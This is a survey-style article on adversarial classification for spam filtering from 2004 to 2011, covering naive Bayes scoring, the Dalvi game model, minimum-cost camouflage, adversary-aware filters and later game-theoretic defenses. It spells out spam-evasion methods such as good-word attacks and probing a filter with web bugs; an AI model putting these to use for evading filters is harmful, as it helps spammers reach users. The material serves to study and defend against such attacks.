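# Adversarial classification and adversarial learning as formal problems, 2004–2011

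## Spam filters, scores and opponents who react

Adversarial classification is the study of classifiers whose input comes partly from people who want them to fail. A classifier is a program that assigns items to categories. The standard example is a spam filter, which separates spam from legitimate mail while spammers rewrite their messages to get past it. Between 2004 and 2011, researchers working mostly on spam wrote the first mathematical models of this contest. In these models, the Learner trains and runs the classifier, as a mail provider does, and the Attacker changes its own data to make the classifier err. By convention, malicious items are positive and innocent ones negative, so a false positive is a legitimate message in the spam folder and a false negative is spam in the inbox.

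Goodman, Heckerman and Rounthwaite's *Stopping Spam* dates the first spam to 1978, when a marketing representative advertised a new computer to about 400 people on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. By 2005 spam made up more than two thirds of all e-mail. Carpinter and Hunt's *Tightening the net* calculates what a spammer can earn. If one recipient in 100,000 responds to a mailing of 200 million, the spammer sells 2,000 items. At 50 dollars each and a commission of 25%, that brings in 25,000 dollars, and sending the messages costs next to nothing. A spammer with that income at stake will put some work, though not unlimited work, into getting past a filter, and the message still has to sell something when it arrives.

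### Learning from a fixed distribution

A learned filter works on features, which are measurable properties of a message. In 1998 Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, turned each message into a list of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every word that occurred in it, ignoring word order and repetition. They added about 35 phrases, such as "be over 21", and about 20 other properties, such as the type of domain the sender used, and kept the 500 most informative features. Their 1,789 messages were already labeled junk or legitimate. The first 1,538 to arrive were the training data, from which the program estimated its probabilities. The last 251 were the test data, kept out of training to measure how the filter did on new mail. It caught 98.3% of the junk among them and blocked no legitimate messages.

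Such a result is informative about next month's mail only under an assumption, usually that every message, whether in the training set, the test set or the future, is an independent draw from one fixed probability distribution. Statisticians abbreviate this to i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed. Much of learning theory rests on it. Kearns and Li explain in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that the assumption lets a learning algorithm ignore items so rare that they hardly ever appear in training, because they will hardly ever appear later either and so add almost nothing to the error.

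An attacker looks for the messages that a filter misclassifies. Pill advertisements padded with academic vocabulary may have been so rare in last year's mail that misclassifying them did not hurt a filter's test score. Once spammers notice that such messages get through, they send more of them. The old score was correct for the old distribution of mail, but the filter's own success has helped to change that distribution.

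Mail also changes for reasons unrelated to filters. This is called concept drift, which Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, describes as a learning problem that is not stationary over time. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, collected examples from 2002 and 2003. Words from the "Nigerian money" fraud surged in one week of a spam archive. A craze for playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men filled inboxes in the spring of 2003 and then died away. The word "christmas" surged late in the year. When Fawcett combined a spam archive with a record of legitimate mail, the weekly share of spam also varied, from about 67% to 99%.

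A Learner can cope with much of this by retraining on recent messages, since seasonal changes such as Christmas do not depend on which filter is running. Fawcett treated the adaptation of spammers as a separate cause of drift. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which contains the first formal game between a classifier and its opponent, stated the difference precisely. Methods for concept drift let the process that generates the data change over time, but not as a function of the classifier, which is how it changes when there is an Attacker. Retraining on last month's spam then prepares the filter for messages written to evade last month's filter. The two causes are hard to tell apart in an archive, where a fall in the word "viagra" may mean fewer advertisements for it or more spellings like "v.ia.g.ra". They still call for different responses, because a Learner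 who knows what the Attacker wants can try to predict the next change.

### From word frequencies to a score

Naive Bayes, the method of Sahami and colleagues, was the de facto standard for spam filtering in 2004. It starts from Bayes' rule, which implies that the probability that a message with features *x*₁ to *x*ₙ is spam is proportional to the share of spam in all mail times the probability that a spam message has those features. The same holds for legitimate mail, with the same constant of proportionality, so the constant cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities.

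Nobody can estimate the probability of a whole message directly, because 500 yes-or-no features allow 2⁵⁰⁰ different messages. The "naive" step is to assume that, within spam and within legitimate mail, the features occur independently of one another. The probability of the message then becomes a product of one factor per feature, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legit}\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

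The left side is the log odds of spam. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one feature, and training consists of counting how often the feature occurs in each kind of mail. Suppose a word appears in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate messages. Its presence contributes ln(0.20/0.02), or about +2.3, and its absence contributes ln(0.80/0.98), or about −0.2. The sum is easier to compute if it starts from a constant, the total of every word's absence contribution, and adds a weight for each word that is present. The weight is the difference the word's presence makes, here about +2.5. Words more common in legitimate mail get negative weights.

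The independence assumption is false because words such as "pills" and "cheap" tend to appear together. Naive Bayes still counts them as separate pieces of evidence. Sahami and colleagues did not think the resulting probabilities were very accurate, but the filter only has to place messages on the correct side of a threshold.

Maximum entropy, which statisticians know as logistic regression, assumes that the log odds of spam are a weighted sum of the features, and it does not model how the words arise. Training picks the weights that make the known labels most probable given the messages. The finished filter has the same form as naive Bayes but different weights, which can change how much spam it catches. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* found that, on Hotmail messages from May 2004, maximum entropy missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when both had a false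 positive rate of 10%. Both filters are linear classifiers, which add up one weight per feature and flag an item if the total exceeds a threshold.

The choice of threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A user can delete spam from the inbox in a second, but may never see a job offer that was sent to the spam folder. Fawcett reports the view of Ken Schneider, an executive at the filtering company BrightMail, that blocking even a small amount of legitimate mail defeats the purpose of filtering, because users must then go through the spam folder by hand. Losing even one important message can make a customer doubt the provider's whole service.

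Let λ be the number of missed spam messages that are as bad as one blocked legitimate message. If the probabilities are right, the best rule flags a message only when the odds of spam exceed λ, which means that the score must exceed ln λ. Sahami and colleagues required 99.9% certainty, which makes λ equal to 999 and the threshold about 6.9. In 2000 Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues tested a filter against that standard in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*. One version caught about 74% of the spam, and 99.4% of what it blocked was spam. At λ = 999, however, its weighted error was more than four times that of having no filter, and the arithmetic implies that this was mostly due to two blocked legitimate messages out of 2,412. They concluded that such a filter was not viable if the provider deletes what it blocks. The right value of λ is uncertain, and Carpinter and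 Hunt found no evidence that a false positive is 9 or 999 times as bad as a false negative. It is not disputed that a false positive is worse, and this favours the Attacker, because a cautious Learner raises the threshold and the spammer then doesn't have to lower a message's score as far to get it through.

### A filter with seven words

A small invented filter shows the arithmetic. Its constant includes the threshold, so the filter flags a message when the message's total score exceeds 0.

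| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| constant | −0.5 |
| pills | +2.0 |
| cheap | +1.5 |
| linguistics | −2.4 |
| thesis | −1.6 |
| meeting | −1.0 |
| ok | −0.7 |
| regards | −0.5 |

The spam message "pills cheap" scores −0.5 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.0, and the filter flags it. The message's gap is its distance from the threshold of 0, so the Attacker has to lower the score by at least 3.0. A legitimate "thesis meeting regards" scores −3.6 and passes. A colleague's note whose only listed words are "cheap" and "ok" scores 0.3, so the filter flags it too, which is a false positive. If the Learner raises the threshold to 0.5 to let such notes through, the gap of "pills cheap" shrinks to 2.5.

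The large negative weight on "linguistics", odd as it looks, has a precedent in the research data. Private mail is hard to publish, so Androutsopoulos and colleagues built a public collection, Ling-Spam, from 481 spam messages and 2,412 messages sent to a mailing list for linguists. In such a collection, linguists' jargon is a sign that a message is legitimate.

### Repairs and theory before 2004

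Operators were responding to spammers' tactics long before anyone modelled the contest. In Fawcett's account, simple filters on message headers caught early spam, which had subject lines like "MAKE MONEY FAST!". When filters began to scan the text as well, spammers split telltale words with punctuation or with formatting code that was invisible on the reader's screen. Some filters then removed these insertions and counted them as further evidence of spam. According to Carpinter and Hunt, adding a few random characters defeated simple filters that compared each message with a fingerprint of known spam, and forging the sender address got round a blacklist. Where a filter and its rules were free to download, a spammer could test a message against them before sending it. Dalvi and colleagues described the state of the art as "repeated, manual, ad hoc reconstruction of the classifier".

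Theorists had meanwhile studied an opponent who corrupts the training data. In 1985 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a model in which each training example has a fixed chance of being corrupt, and an adversary with unlimited computing power chooses what the corrupt examples contain. Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can get its error below ε unless the share of corrupt examples is less than ε/(1+ε). For 90% accuracy, fewer than about 9% of the examples can be corrupt. They took two possible labeling rules that differ only on rare items and showed that, once corruption reaches the limit, the adversary can make the data look identical under both, so no algorithm can tell which rule is correct.

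This line of work is still active. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared Valiant's adversary, who corrupts a random subset of the examples, with one who reads the whole data set first and chooses which to corrupt. They proved the two essentially equivalent for efficient algorithms that must work under every distribution. But when the distribution is fixed in advance, the second adversary can be far harder to withstand, under a standard cryptographic assumption. They also note that the problem is closely connected to data poisoning, the modern name for attacks on training data.

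A spammer rewriting an advertisement poses a different problem. In Valiant's model, the adversary corrupts the training examples, and the finished classifier faces clean items from the original distribution. In evasion, the Attacker changes an item when the classifier is already in use, and the training data may be sound. Valiant's adversary also faces no penalty for its changes, whereas a spammer who garbles the message too much attracts no customers.

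Similar contests were going on in fraud detection, network security and web search. Spam became the testbed largely because researchers could get hold of it. Fawcett observed that anyone can open a mail account and collect spam, whereas banks do not publish fraudulent transactions. Dalvi and colleagues also cited, among other reasons, spam's practical importance and how quickly spammers adapt. They admitted that spam could not test one part of their model, which dealt with the resources needed to gather information, because a computer can read the words of a message with almost no effort. Those resources matter a great deal in counter-terrorism.

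### Games and hard problems

Game theory can be used to reason about an opponent with its own interests. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives a small example in which the order of play changes the result. One player picks a row and the other a column. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first, then the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
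| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the row player does better with Up whatever the column player does. The column player can foresee this and picks Left, so each gets 1. Up and Left form a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by changing only its own choice. Up is also the row player's minimax strategy, the choice that minimizes the worst possible loss, since Up yields at least 1 and Down may yield 0.

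If the row player moves first, publicly and irreversibly, the game becomes a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it and responds. If the leader commits to Down, the follower's best response is Right, and the leader gets 2 instead of 1. Announcing Down without committing to it would not work, because the column player knows the row player would be tempted to switch to Up afterwards.

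In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, these differences disappear if players can choose at random between their options. Conitzer shows that the minimax, Nash and Stackelberg solutions then coincide for the player who would lead. Spam filtering is not zero-sum, because a blocked job offer hurts the provider without helping the spammer, and the hours a spammer spends rewording an advertisement don't benefit the provider. Anyone modeling it therefore has to decide who moves first and what each side can see.

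The other difficulty is computation. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, and computer scientists generally consider such algorithms efficient. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which strongly suggests that no efficient method solves every case. Conitzer points out that a polynomial-time algorithm can find a leader's best commitment from a table of payoffs, even when the leader may randomise, whereas no such algorithm was known for finding a Nash equilibrium in two-player games generally. But the running time depends on the size of the table, and a table with a row for every possible spam filter would be too large to write down.

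## Adversarial classification as a game (Dalvi and colleagues, 2004)

Dalvi and colleagues presented their model in August 2004 at KDD, a data-mining conference. They gave the Learner and the Attacker each a utility function. They worked out how the Attacker should change each message when the filter is ordinary naive Bayes, and which filter does best against those changes.

### What each side gains and pays

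The Learner chooses a function *C* that gives every message a label. The Attacker chooses a function *A* that turns a message *x* into *A*(*x*). The Attacker changes only malicious messages, so *A*(*x*) = *x* for legitimate mail. Before the Attacker acts, messages of both classes are independent draws from fixed distributions, as in ordinary learning theory.

The Learner's utility *U*_C(*y*_C, *y*) is what it gains by giving the label *y*_C to a message whose true class is *y*. It is positive for correct labels and negative for errors. Measuring feature *i* costs the Learner *V*ᵢ, so it may leave some features out. The Attacker's utility *U*_A(*y*_C, *y*) is positive when a malicious message gets a negative label, and zero for legitimate mail whatever its label. Changing feature *i* from *x*ᵢ to *x*ᵢ′ costs the Attacker *W*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ′), and the cost *W*(*x*, *x*′) of changing a whole message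 is the sum over its features. The two sides try to maximize these expected utilities:

$$U_C=\sum_{(x,y)}P(x,y)\Big[U_C\big(C(A(x)),y\big)-\sum_{X_i\in X_C(x)}V_i\Big]$$

$$U_A=\sum_{(x,y)}P(x,y)\Big[U_A\big(C(A(x)),y\big)-W\big(x,A(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *P*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of an original message *x* of class *y*, and *X*_C(*x*) is the set of features the Learner measures. Both formulas contain *C*(*A*(*x*)), the label the Learner assigns to the message after the Attacker rewrites it, so neither side can calculate its utility without knowing the other's function.

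For a spammer, *W* mostly stands for the sales lost by garbling the message. Some later game models left out this loss. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) objects that the adversary in existing approaches only has to evade detection, without considering the quality of the data it produces. *W* does account for the damage, but it adds up a separate cost for each feature, so it misses the way three substitutions that are harmless separately may make a sentence unreadable together.

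### Why each side moves only once

The standard solution of such a game is a Nash equilibrium. Dalvi and colleagues considered a special case with binary costs, in which the Attacker either can turn one given message into another at a cost of 1 or cannot do it at all. They stated a theorem that this game always has a Nash equilibrium, which an algorithm can find in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. They omitted the proof for lack of space.

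That number is enormous, because *n* yes-or-no features allow 2ⁿ messages. The calculation also requires the exact probability of every message, which neither side has in practice. With general costs the problem is harder still, because the Learner can choose any labeling of the messages. The seven-word filter in the example distinguishes 2⁷ = 128 messages, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, ways to divide them into spam and legitimate mail. For games that are not zero-sum, the best algorithms known in 2004 took time exponential in the number of such options in the worst case.

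Dalvi and colleagues also objected on practical grounds that equilibrium strategies assume an optimal opponent, which they considered highly unrealistic here, and standard game theory gives no guidance on playing against any other kind. They left the general existence and form of equilibria as an open question and studied a short sequence of moves. The Learner first trains naive Bayes on clean data as if there were no Attacker. The Attacker then makes the best changes against that filter, and the Learner replaces the filter with the best one against those changes.

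The Attacker sees the first filter before moving, as a follower does in a Stackelberg game, but the Learner, unlike a Stackelberg leader, chooses that filter without anticipating the Attacker's response. The practical objection still partly applies, because the Learner designs the replacement filter assuming that the Attacker's changes were optimal.

### The cheapest disguise

Suppose naive Bayes flags a spam message *x*. To get it through, the Attacker must lower its score by at least its gap. Changing feature *i* to *x*ᵢ′ lowers the score by some amount, written ΔLO for the difference in log odds, and costs *W*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ′). The Attacker wants the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap. This is an integer linear program, a problem of minimizing a weighted sum of whole-number variables under linear constraints:

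$$\min\sum_i\sum_{x_i'}W_i(x_i,x_i')\,\delta_{i,x_i'}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\sum_{x_i'}\Delta LO_{i,x_i'}\,\delta_{i,x_i'}\ \ge\ \text{gap}(x)$$

Each variable δ is 1 if the Attacker makes the corresponding change and 0 if not, and each feature can change to at most one new value. Dalvi and colleagues called the resulting message the minimum-cost camouflage of *x*, or MCC(*x*). If the changes cost less than Δ*U*_A, the difference in the Attacker's utility between a delivered and a blocked message, the Attacker sends MCC(*x*), and otherwise sends the original.

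In the example filter, "pills cheap" has a gap of 3.0. Suppose the Attacker can only add words, at 0.1 per character. "Linguistics" then costs 1.1 and lowers the score by 2.4, while "ok" costs 0.2 and lowers it by 0.7. These are the best combinations, with two that come from simpler rules:

| Words added | Score lowered by | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| linguistics, ok | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| thesis, meeting, ok | 3.3 | 1.5 |
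| linguistics, thesis (heaviest first) | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| ok, thesis, linguistics (most weight per character first) | 4.7 | 1.9 |

The lowest-cost disguise is "pills cheap linguistics ok", with a score of −0.1. A spammer who adds the heaviest words first overshoots the gap, at a cost of 1.7. Adding words in order of weight per character costs 1.9, because "ok" and "thesis" together fall short by 0.7 and the spammer then has to add "linguistics" too. If every word cost the same, adding the heaviest first would always be optimal.

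The difficulty is the same as in the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses which whole items to pack in a bag of limited capacity to get the greatest total value. Dalvi and colleagues noted that the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, reduces to the Attacker's problem, so the Attacker's problem is NP-hard too.

Rounding still makes the problem manageable. Express each reduction in tenths, so that the gap is 30 and the five available words contribute 24, 16, 10, 7 and 5. Let *F*(*i*, *w*) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by *w* units using only the first *i* words. If word *i* contributes *r*ᵢ and costs *c*ᵢ, the Attacker either leaves it out or uses it, so

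$$F(i,w)=\min\{\,F(i-1,w),\ \ F(i-1,w-r_i)+c_i\,\}$$

If "linguistics" is last in the list, the lowest cost of reaching 30 without it is 1.5. With it, 6 units remain, which "ok" covers at a cost of 0.2, bringing the total to 1.3. This method, called dynamic programming, solves each smaller problem once and stores the answer, which avoids checking every subset of words. The running time grows at most in proportion to the gap, measured in rounded units, times the total number of values the features can take. Finer rounding gives a more accurate answer but takes longer.

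The Attacker can skip the calculation for some messages. It takes the change with the best ratio of gap reduction to cost and scales that cost up to the whole gap. If the result is too high, no combination of changes can be worthwhile, and the Attacker leaves the message alone. Messages with very large gaps are most likely to fail this test.

### The Learner's reply

The Attacker's changes leave the proportion of spam and the distribution of legitimate mail as they were. They affect only the probability of seeing a given message *x*′ when the sender is a spammer. The Learner therefore replaces *P*(*x*′|+), the probability of *x*′ given spam, with the total probability of all the original spam that the Attacker would have turned into *x*′:

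$$P_A(x'\mid+)=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid+)$$

The rest of naive Bayes stays the same. Suppose that "linguistics" occurs in 1% of spam and "ok" in 5%. Four spam messages end up as "pills cheap linguistics ok": the full message, which the old filter already passed, and the versions without "linguistics", without "ok", and without both. Under the independence assumption, the version without "linguistics" is 99 times as probable in spam as the full message, the version without "ok" is 19 times as probable, and "pills cheap" is 99 × 19 = 1,881 times as probable. The four probabilities add up to 2,000 times the old one. Since ln 2,000 is about 7.6, the score rises from −0.1 to 7.5, and the new filter flags the disguised message.

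The reply also makes the filter more lenient. The old filter flagged the colleague's note containing "cheap" and "ok", which scored 0.3. A spammer could have added "thesis" to such a message at a cost of 0.6, so an optimal spammer whose gain exceeds that cost would never send it unchanged. The note's probability given spam therefore falls to zero, and the new filter lets it through. For the same reason, the new filter passes an undisguised "pills cheap", as long as disguising it would have been worth the cost to a spammer.

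The Learner in a realistic filter cannot check every possible original message, so Dalvi and colleagues use a theorem to narrow the search. Suppose that *x*′ is the lowest-cost disguise of *x*. Then *x*′ is also the lowest-cost disguise of any message in which the Attacker has made only some of the changes that turn *x* into *x*′. If there were a lower-cost way to finish from that message, the Attacker could have used it when starting from *x* and lowered the total cost. The argument assumes that costs satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning a direct change never costs more than a change in two steps.

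The Learner can therefore start from *x*′ and undo one change at a time, keeping the changes whose reversal gives a message with *x*′ as its lowest-cost disguise. Any other originals must come from reversing combinations of these changes. Adding up the probabilities of the messages found by single reversals gives a lower bound on the camouflaged spam. Including all the combinations, whether or not each really leads to *x*′, gives an upper bound. In the example, the lower bound is 99 + 19 = 118 times the old probability of *x*′, and the upper bound is 1,999 times. The lower bound already gives a score of about 4.7, so the Learner can flag the message without going further. Dalvi and colleagues found that the lower bound alone worked well in practice.

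### The spam experiments

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on Ling-Spam, the linguists' collection, and on Email-Data, which has 789 spam messages and 642 legitimate ones about conferences and jobs. They used ten-fold cross-validation, splitting each collection into ten parts and using each part once as test data.

The Attacker gained 20 for every spam message that got through and could disguise messages in one of three ways. In the first, it lost 1 for each word it added, so it could add about 20 words before the losses cancelled the gain. In the second, it lost 0.1 for each added character, which allowed about 200 characters. In the third, it replaced words with synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary of word relations, and lost 1 per replacement. The Learner gained 1 for each correct label and lost 1 for each missed spam message. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each blocked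 legitimate message, so its filter flagged a message only if the odds of spam exceeded 5.5, 50.5 or 500.5, respectively.

The table gives the number of Ling-Spam's 481 spam messages that each filter missed, at penalties of 10, 100 and 1,000 in that order.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 94 / 124 / 165 | |
| added words | 481 / 481 / 481 | 93 / 123 / 164 |
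| added characters | 477 / 477 / 477 | 94 / 124 / 165 |
| synonyms | 408 / 413 / 414 | 164 / 196 / 229 |

Adding words got every spam message past naive Bayes. The adversary-aware filter missed almost exactly as many messages as naive Bayes had before the attack. This makes sense because the Attacker had no reason to alter spam that was already getting through. Substituting synonyms did less damage to naive Bayes, but the new filter recovered less of the loss.

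The new filter also blocked fewer legitimate messages. Naive Bayes blocked two at the lowest penalty and one at each of the others, while the new filter blocked none, except for one in the synonym attack at the lowest penalty. A single false positive matters a great deal at a penalty of 1,000, where the counts imply an average utility per message of about 0.54 for naive Bayes without any attack and 0.89 for the new filter facing added words. The Learner did better with an Attacker than without one because almost all the spam that naive Bayes used to catch now showed signs of alteration, so the new filter could let through unaltered messages that merely looked like spam.

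The Attacker in these tests had the utility, costs and strategy that the Learner assumed. The results therefore show that the Learner's reply works when the assumptions are true, but give little evidence of how it would perform against a spammer who departs from them. At a penalty of 10, naive Bayes caught 387 of the original spam messages, and the word-adding Attacker could disguise all of them at an acceptable cost. By the formula for *P*_A, the new filter would pass all 387 if spammers sent them unchanged. A Learner could catch them by running the old filter alongside the new one, but that would bring back the old filter's false positives.

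### Why the repeated game oscillated

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for more rounds. After each round, the Attacker trained a naive Bayes model to imitate the current filter's labels and chose its next disguises against that model. The Learner then computed its response. The model performed nearly as well as the filter it imitated, so the Attacker was not responding to an artificially weak opponent.

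When spammers could add words to messages in the Ling-Spam experiments, the game never reached an equilibrium, and the Learner's utility alternated between two values. For example, if "linguistics" and "thesis" are the best words to add in round one, spammers add them to everything, and the next model no longer counts them as signs of legitimate mail. Spammers then switch to other words in round two, so "linguistics" and "thesis" disappear from spam. The following model counts them as signs of legitimate mail again, and spammers return to them in round three. The adversary-aware filter still did better than plain naive Bayes in every round.

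The cycle may be partly due to each new model learning only from the latest round. A Learner who also kept older spam would still see "linguistics" in it. But the cycle also has a strategic cause, because each side made one predictable choice per round and the other could always find a profitable response. The same happens in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Neither player can settle on heads or tails, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random.

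### Attackers and Learners with incomplete information

The Attacker in this model knows the trained filter, including its word probabilities, and each side knows the other's utilities and costs. Dalvi and colleagues admitted that this was unlikely in practice, but they thought it plausible that each side could make a rough guess. They left the case of incomplete information for future work.

Daniel Lowd, who was in the same department and had commented on a draft of the paper, took up the problem a year later. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called the assumption of perfect knowledge "unrealistic" and "rarely true in practice". They argued that an attacker has to learn about a filter from prior knowledge, observation and experiment, and they studied one who submits test messages.

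Their objection concerns what the Attacker knows. The Learner's side of the assumption is at least as demanding, because the sum for *P*_A depends on knowing exactly which disguise a spammer would pick. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, replaced that certainty with probabilities. Adversarial risk analysis is a method of decision analysis that advises one side in a conflict and treats the opponent's choice as an uncertain event. In place of the total probability of the originals that certainly become *x*′, the Learner uses a weighted sum:

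$$\sum_{x}p(x\to x'\mid x,+)\,P(x\mid+)$$

The weight *p*(*x* → *x*′ | *x*, +) is the Learner's probability that a spammer holding *x* would turn it into *x*′. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, every weight is 0 or 1. To estimate the weights, Naveiro and colleagues described the Attacker's gains, costs and attitude to risk with probability distributions. They drew 1,000 sets of values, found the best attack for each set, and counted how often that attack turned *x* into *x*′. The hardest quantity to describe was the Attacker's estimate of its chance of being caught, which depends on what the Attacker thinks the Learner believes about the Attacker, and so on without end. They stopped this regress by modeling the estimate with a distribution centered on the filter's probability that the message is spam.

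They tested the method on three collections with an Attacker who could add up to two words. On Ling-Spam, two added words got all the spam past naive Bayes, while the new method missed 5.7% of it. Both blocked about 4% of legitimate mail. Another experiment allowed one added word and varied the Attacker's estimate of the chance of being caught. When the Attacker behaved much as the Learner assumed, the new method did about as well as the game-theoretic solution with fixed values, but it did worse if the Learner exaggerated its own uncertainty. When the Attacker's estimates differed more from the Learner's assumptions, the game-theoretic solution lost accuracy and the new method was less affected.

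This relaxes the assumption of complete information only by making the Learner uncertain about the Attacker's preferences. The simulated spammers still choose the best attack for those preferences. The method takes a lot of computation because the Learner must run simulations for every possible original of every incoming message. Sampling half of the originals roughly halved the typical running time and lowered accuracy only from 91.9% to 90.5%, but without limits on the Attacker, the number of possible manipulations grows as 2ⁿ. In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020), Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues moved the simulations to the training phase for classifiers that can learn by gradually adjusting their parameters, so the Learner doesn't have to repeat them when classifying new messages.

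In *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, Gaikwad (2026) shows that when a classifier may decline to answer, a defense that stops an Attacker with complete information can fail against one who knows less. For example, a fraud filter might accept transactions below some risk threshold and be able to send 30% of transactions for review. If the Attacker knows the threshold, the filter should review the cases closest to it, so that the Attacker cannot get a transaction accepted just below it. But an Attacker who does not know the threshold can then learn from each review that the threshold is near, which random reviews would not reveal. In the worst case, the number of queries needed to reconstruct the boundary to within an error ε grows like 1/ε under random review but only like log(1/ε) under review near the boundary. The gap disappears for some classifiers and distributions,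 including this one-dimensional filter if the Attacker chooses its queries well, because the accept and reject answers are then enough to locate the boundary.

### When the Attacker expects the new filter

Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that the Attacker believes it still faces a plain naive Bayes classifier, and the Learner's reply depends on this assumption. A spammer who knew that "linguistics" and "ok" had become evidence of a disguise would choose other words or send the advertisement undisguised.

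Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured the value of such knowledge in image recognition. Their attacker cannot see or query the target model, so it prepares slightly altered images against a substitute model and then tries them on the target. The attacker chooses whether to use a substitute trained to resist altered images, and the defender makes the same choice for the target. Across nine attacks and 181 models, attacks worked better on average when the two choices matched. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, images prepared on undefended substitutes reduced the accuracy of undefended targets by 49 percentage points more than images prepared on the best defended substitute did.

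Dalvi and colleagues' Attacker makes the opposite mistake, preparing for an ordinary filter and meeting an adapted one. In Fenaux and colleagues' experiments, that mistake weakened attacks less. Against defended targets on CIFAR-10, even the weakest defended substitute did only 4.6 points better than undefended ones, and on the larger ImageNet collection the average difference was 1.7 points. Fenaux and colleagues concluded that knowing whether a model is defended can sometimes be enough to damage its security. Their results come from images and may not carry over to spam, but they suggest that a Learner should not count on secrecy to protect an adapted filter for long.

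An equilibrium analysis removes the assumption, because each side's choice must be a best response to the other's actual choice. Some researchers kept the problem tractable by restricting the filter to one family of models and training it at equilibrium. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, allowed every possible classifier and simplified the payoffs instead. They pointed out that Dalvi and colleagues had computed only best responses, with each side adapting once.

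In their game, an item comes from an Attacker with probability *p* and otherwise from an ordinary user. The Attacker chooses an attack *v*, receives a reward *R*(*v*), and loses a fixed amount *c*_d if the defender detects it. The defender's payoff is the negative of the Attacker's, minus *c*_fa for each false alarm. In most cases this game has no equilibrium without randomization, for the same reason as the oscillating spam game. If the defender uses one fixed rule, the Attacker switches to an attack that avoids it, and if the Attacker always uses one attack, the defender learns to catch it.

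Although the defender can use any classifier, Dritsoula and colleagues proved that it loses nothing by using only threshold rules on the Attacker's reward. Such a rule flags every item that would earn an Attacker at least some amount *t*. With 128 possible items, this leaves at most 129 rules to consider instead of 2¹²⁸. The defender draws *t* at random. List the possible rewards in increasing order as *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on. An Attacker who moves up from *r*ᵢ₋₁ to *r*ᵢ gains the difference, but its chance of detection rises by the probability βᵢ that the defender sets the threshold at *r*ᵢ. The gain and the added risk cancel if

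$$\beta_i=\frac{r_i-r_{i-1}}{c_d}$$

Over the range where this holds, the Attacker is indifferent between rewards. It must also leave the defender indifferent about flagging each item, so the benefit of detections must equal the harm from false alarms. It does this by attacking only with the most rewarding items, each in proportion to how often ordinary users produce it. Exceptions can occur at the ends of the range.

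The simplified payoffs limit where this applies. The attacker keeps its reward even when the defender detects the attack, which is reasonable for a malicious app that collects personal data before the store removes it. Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledged that this assumption does not fit spam filtering, where a blocked message earns the spammer nothing. They also kept the assumption that both sides know all the payoffs.

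Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, relaxed both restrictions. In their game, the payoffs for detected and undetected attacks can be any functions of the attack, so a blocked message can be worth nothing. The defender also faces several types of Attacker with different objectives and knows only the probability of each type. In equilibrium, both sides must again randomize. The defender's equilibrium strategy is also a minimax strategy, so its average result cannot fall below a known level even if the Attackers play differently. This partly answers Dalvi and colleagues' complaint that equilibrium play is no guide against an opponent who fails to optimize. The guarantee requires the right list of Attacker types and the right probabilities for them. It also requires the game to be essentially zero-sum apart from false alarms,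 with each Attacker's gain equal or proportional to the defender's loss. That is plausible for a bank that reimburses fraud victims, but less so for a mail provider, whose loss from one more advertisement in an inbox has little to do with what the spammer earns from it.

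## Good-word attacks on spam filters (2004–2008)

Dalvi and colleagues gave their Attacker the filter's exact weights. Few spammers had those in 2004, but spammers could still guess some of the words that a filter associates with legitimate mail. Adding these "good words" to an advertisement to lower its spam score is called a good-word attack. Spammers usually put the words at the beginning or end, which keeps the advertisement legible.

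*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) distinguished this form of evasion from attempts to make a filter block legitimate mail by corrupting its training data.

### First tests on working filters

John Graham-Cumming wrote POPFile, a free naive Bayes filter that people trained on their own mail, and described two attacks on it at a 2004 conference at MIT. The first added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the modified messages got through. The second also added a web bug to each message, a remote image that lets the sender detect when the recipient's mail program loads it. Graham-Cumming sent 10,000 of these messages to a single user and trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in those that got through, which produced a small set of words that could get spam past POPFile. The second attack fails if the recipient's mail program does not load remote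 images.

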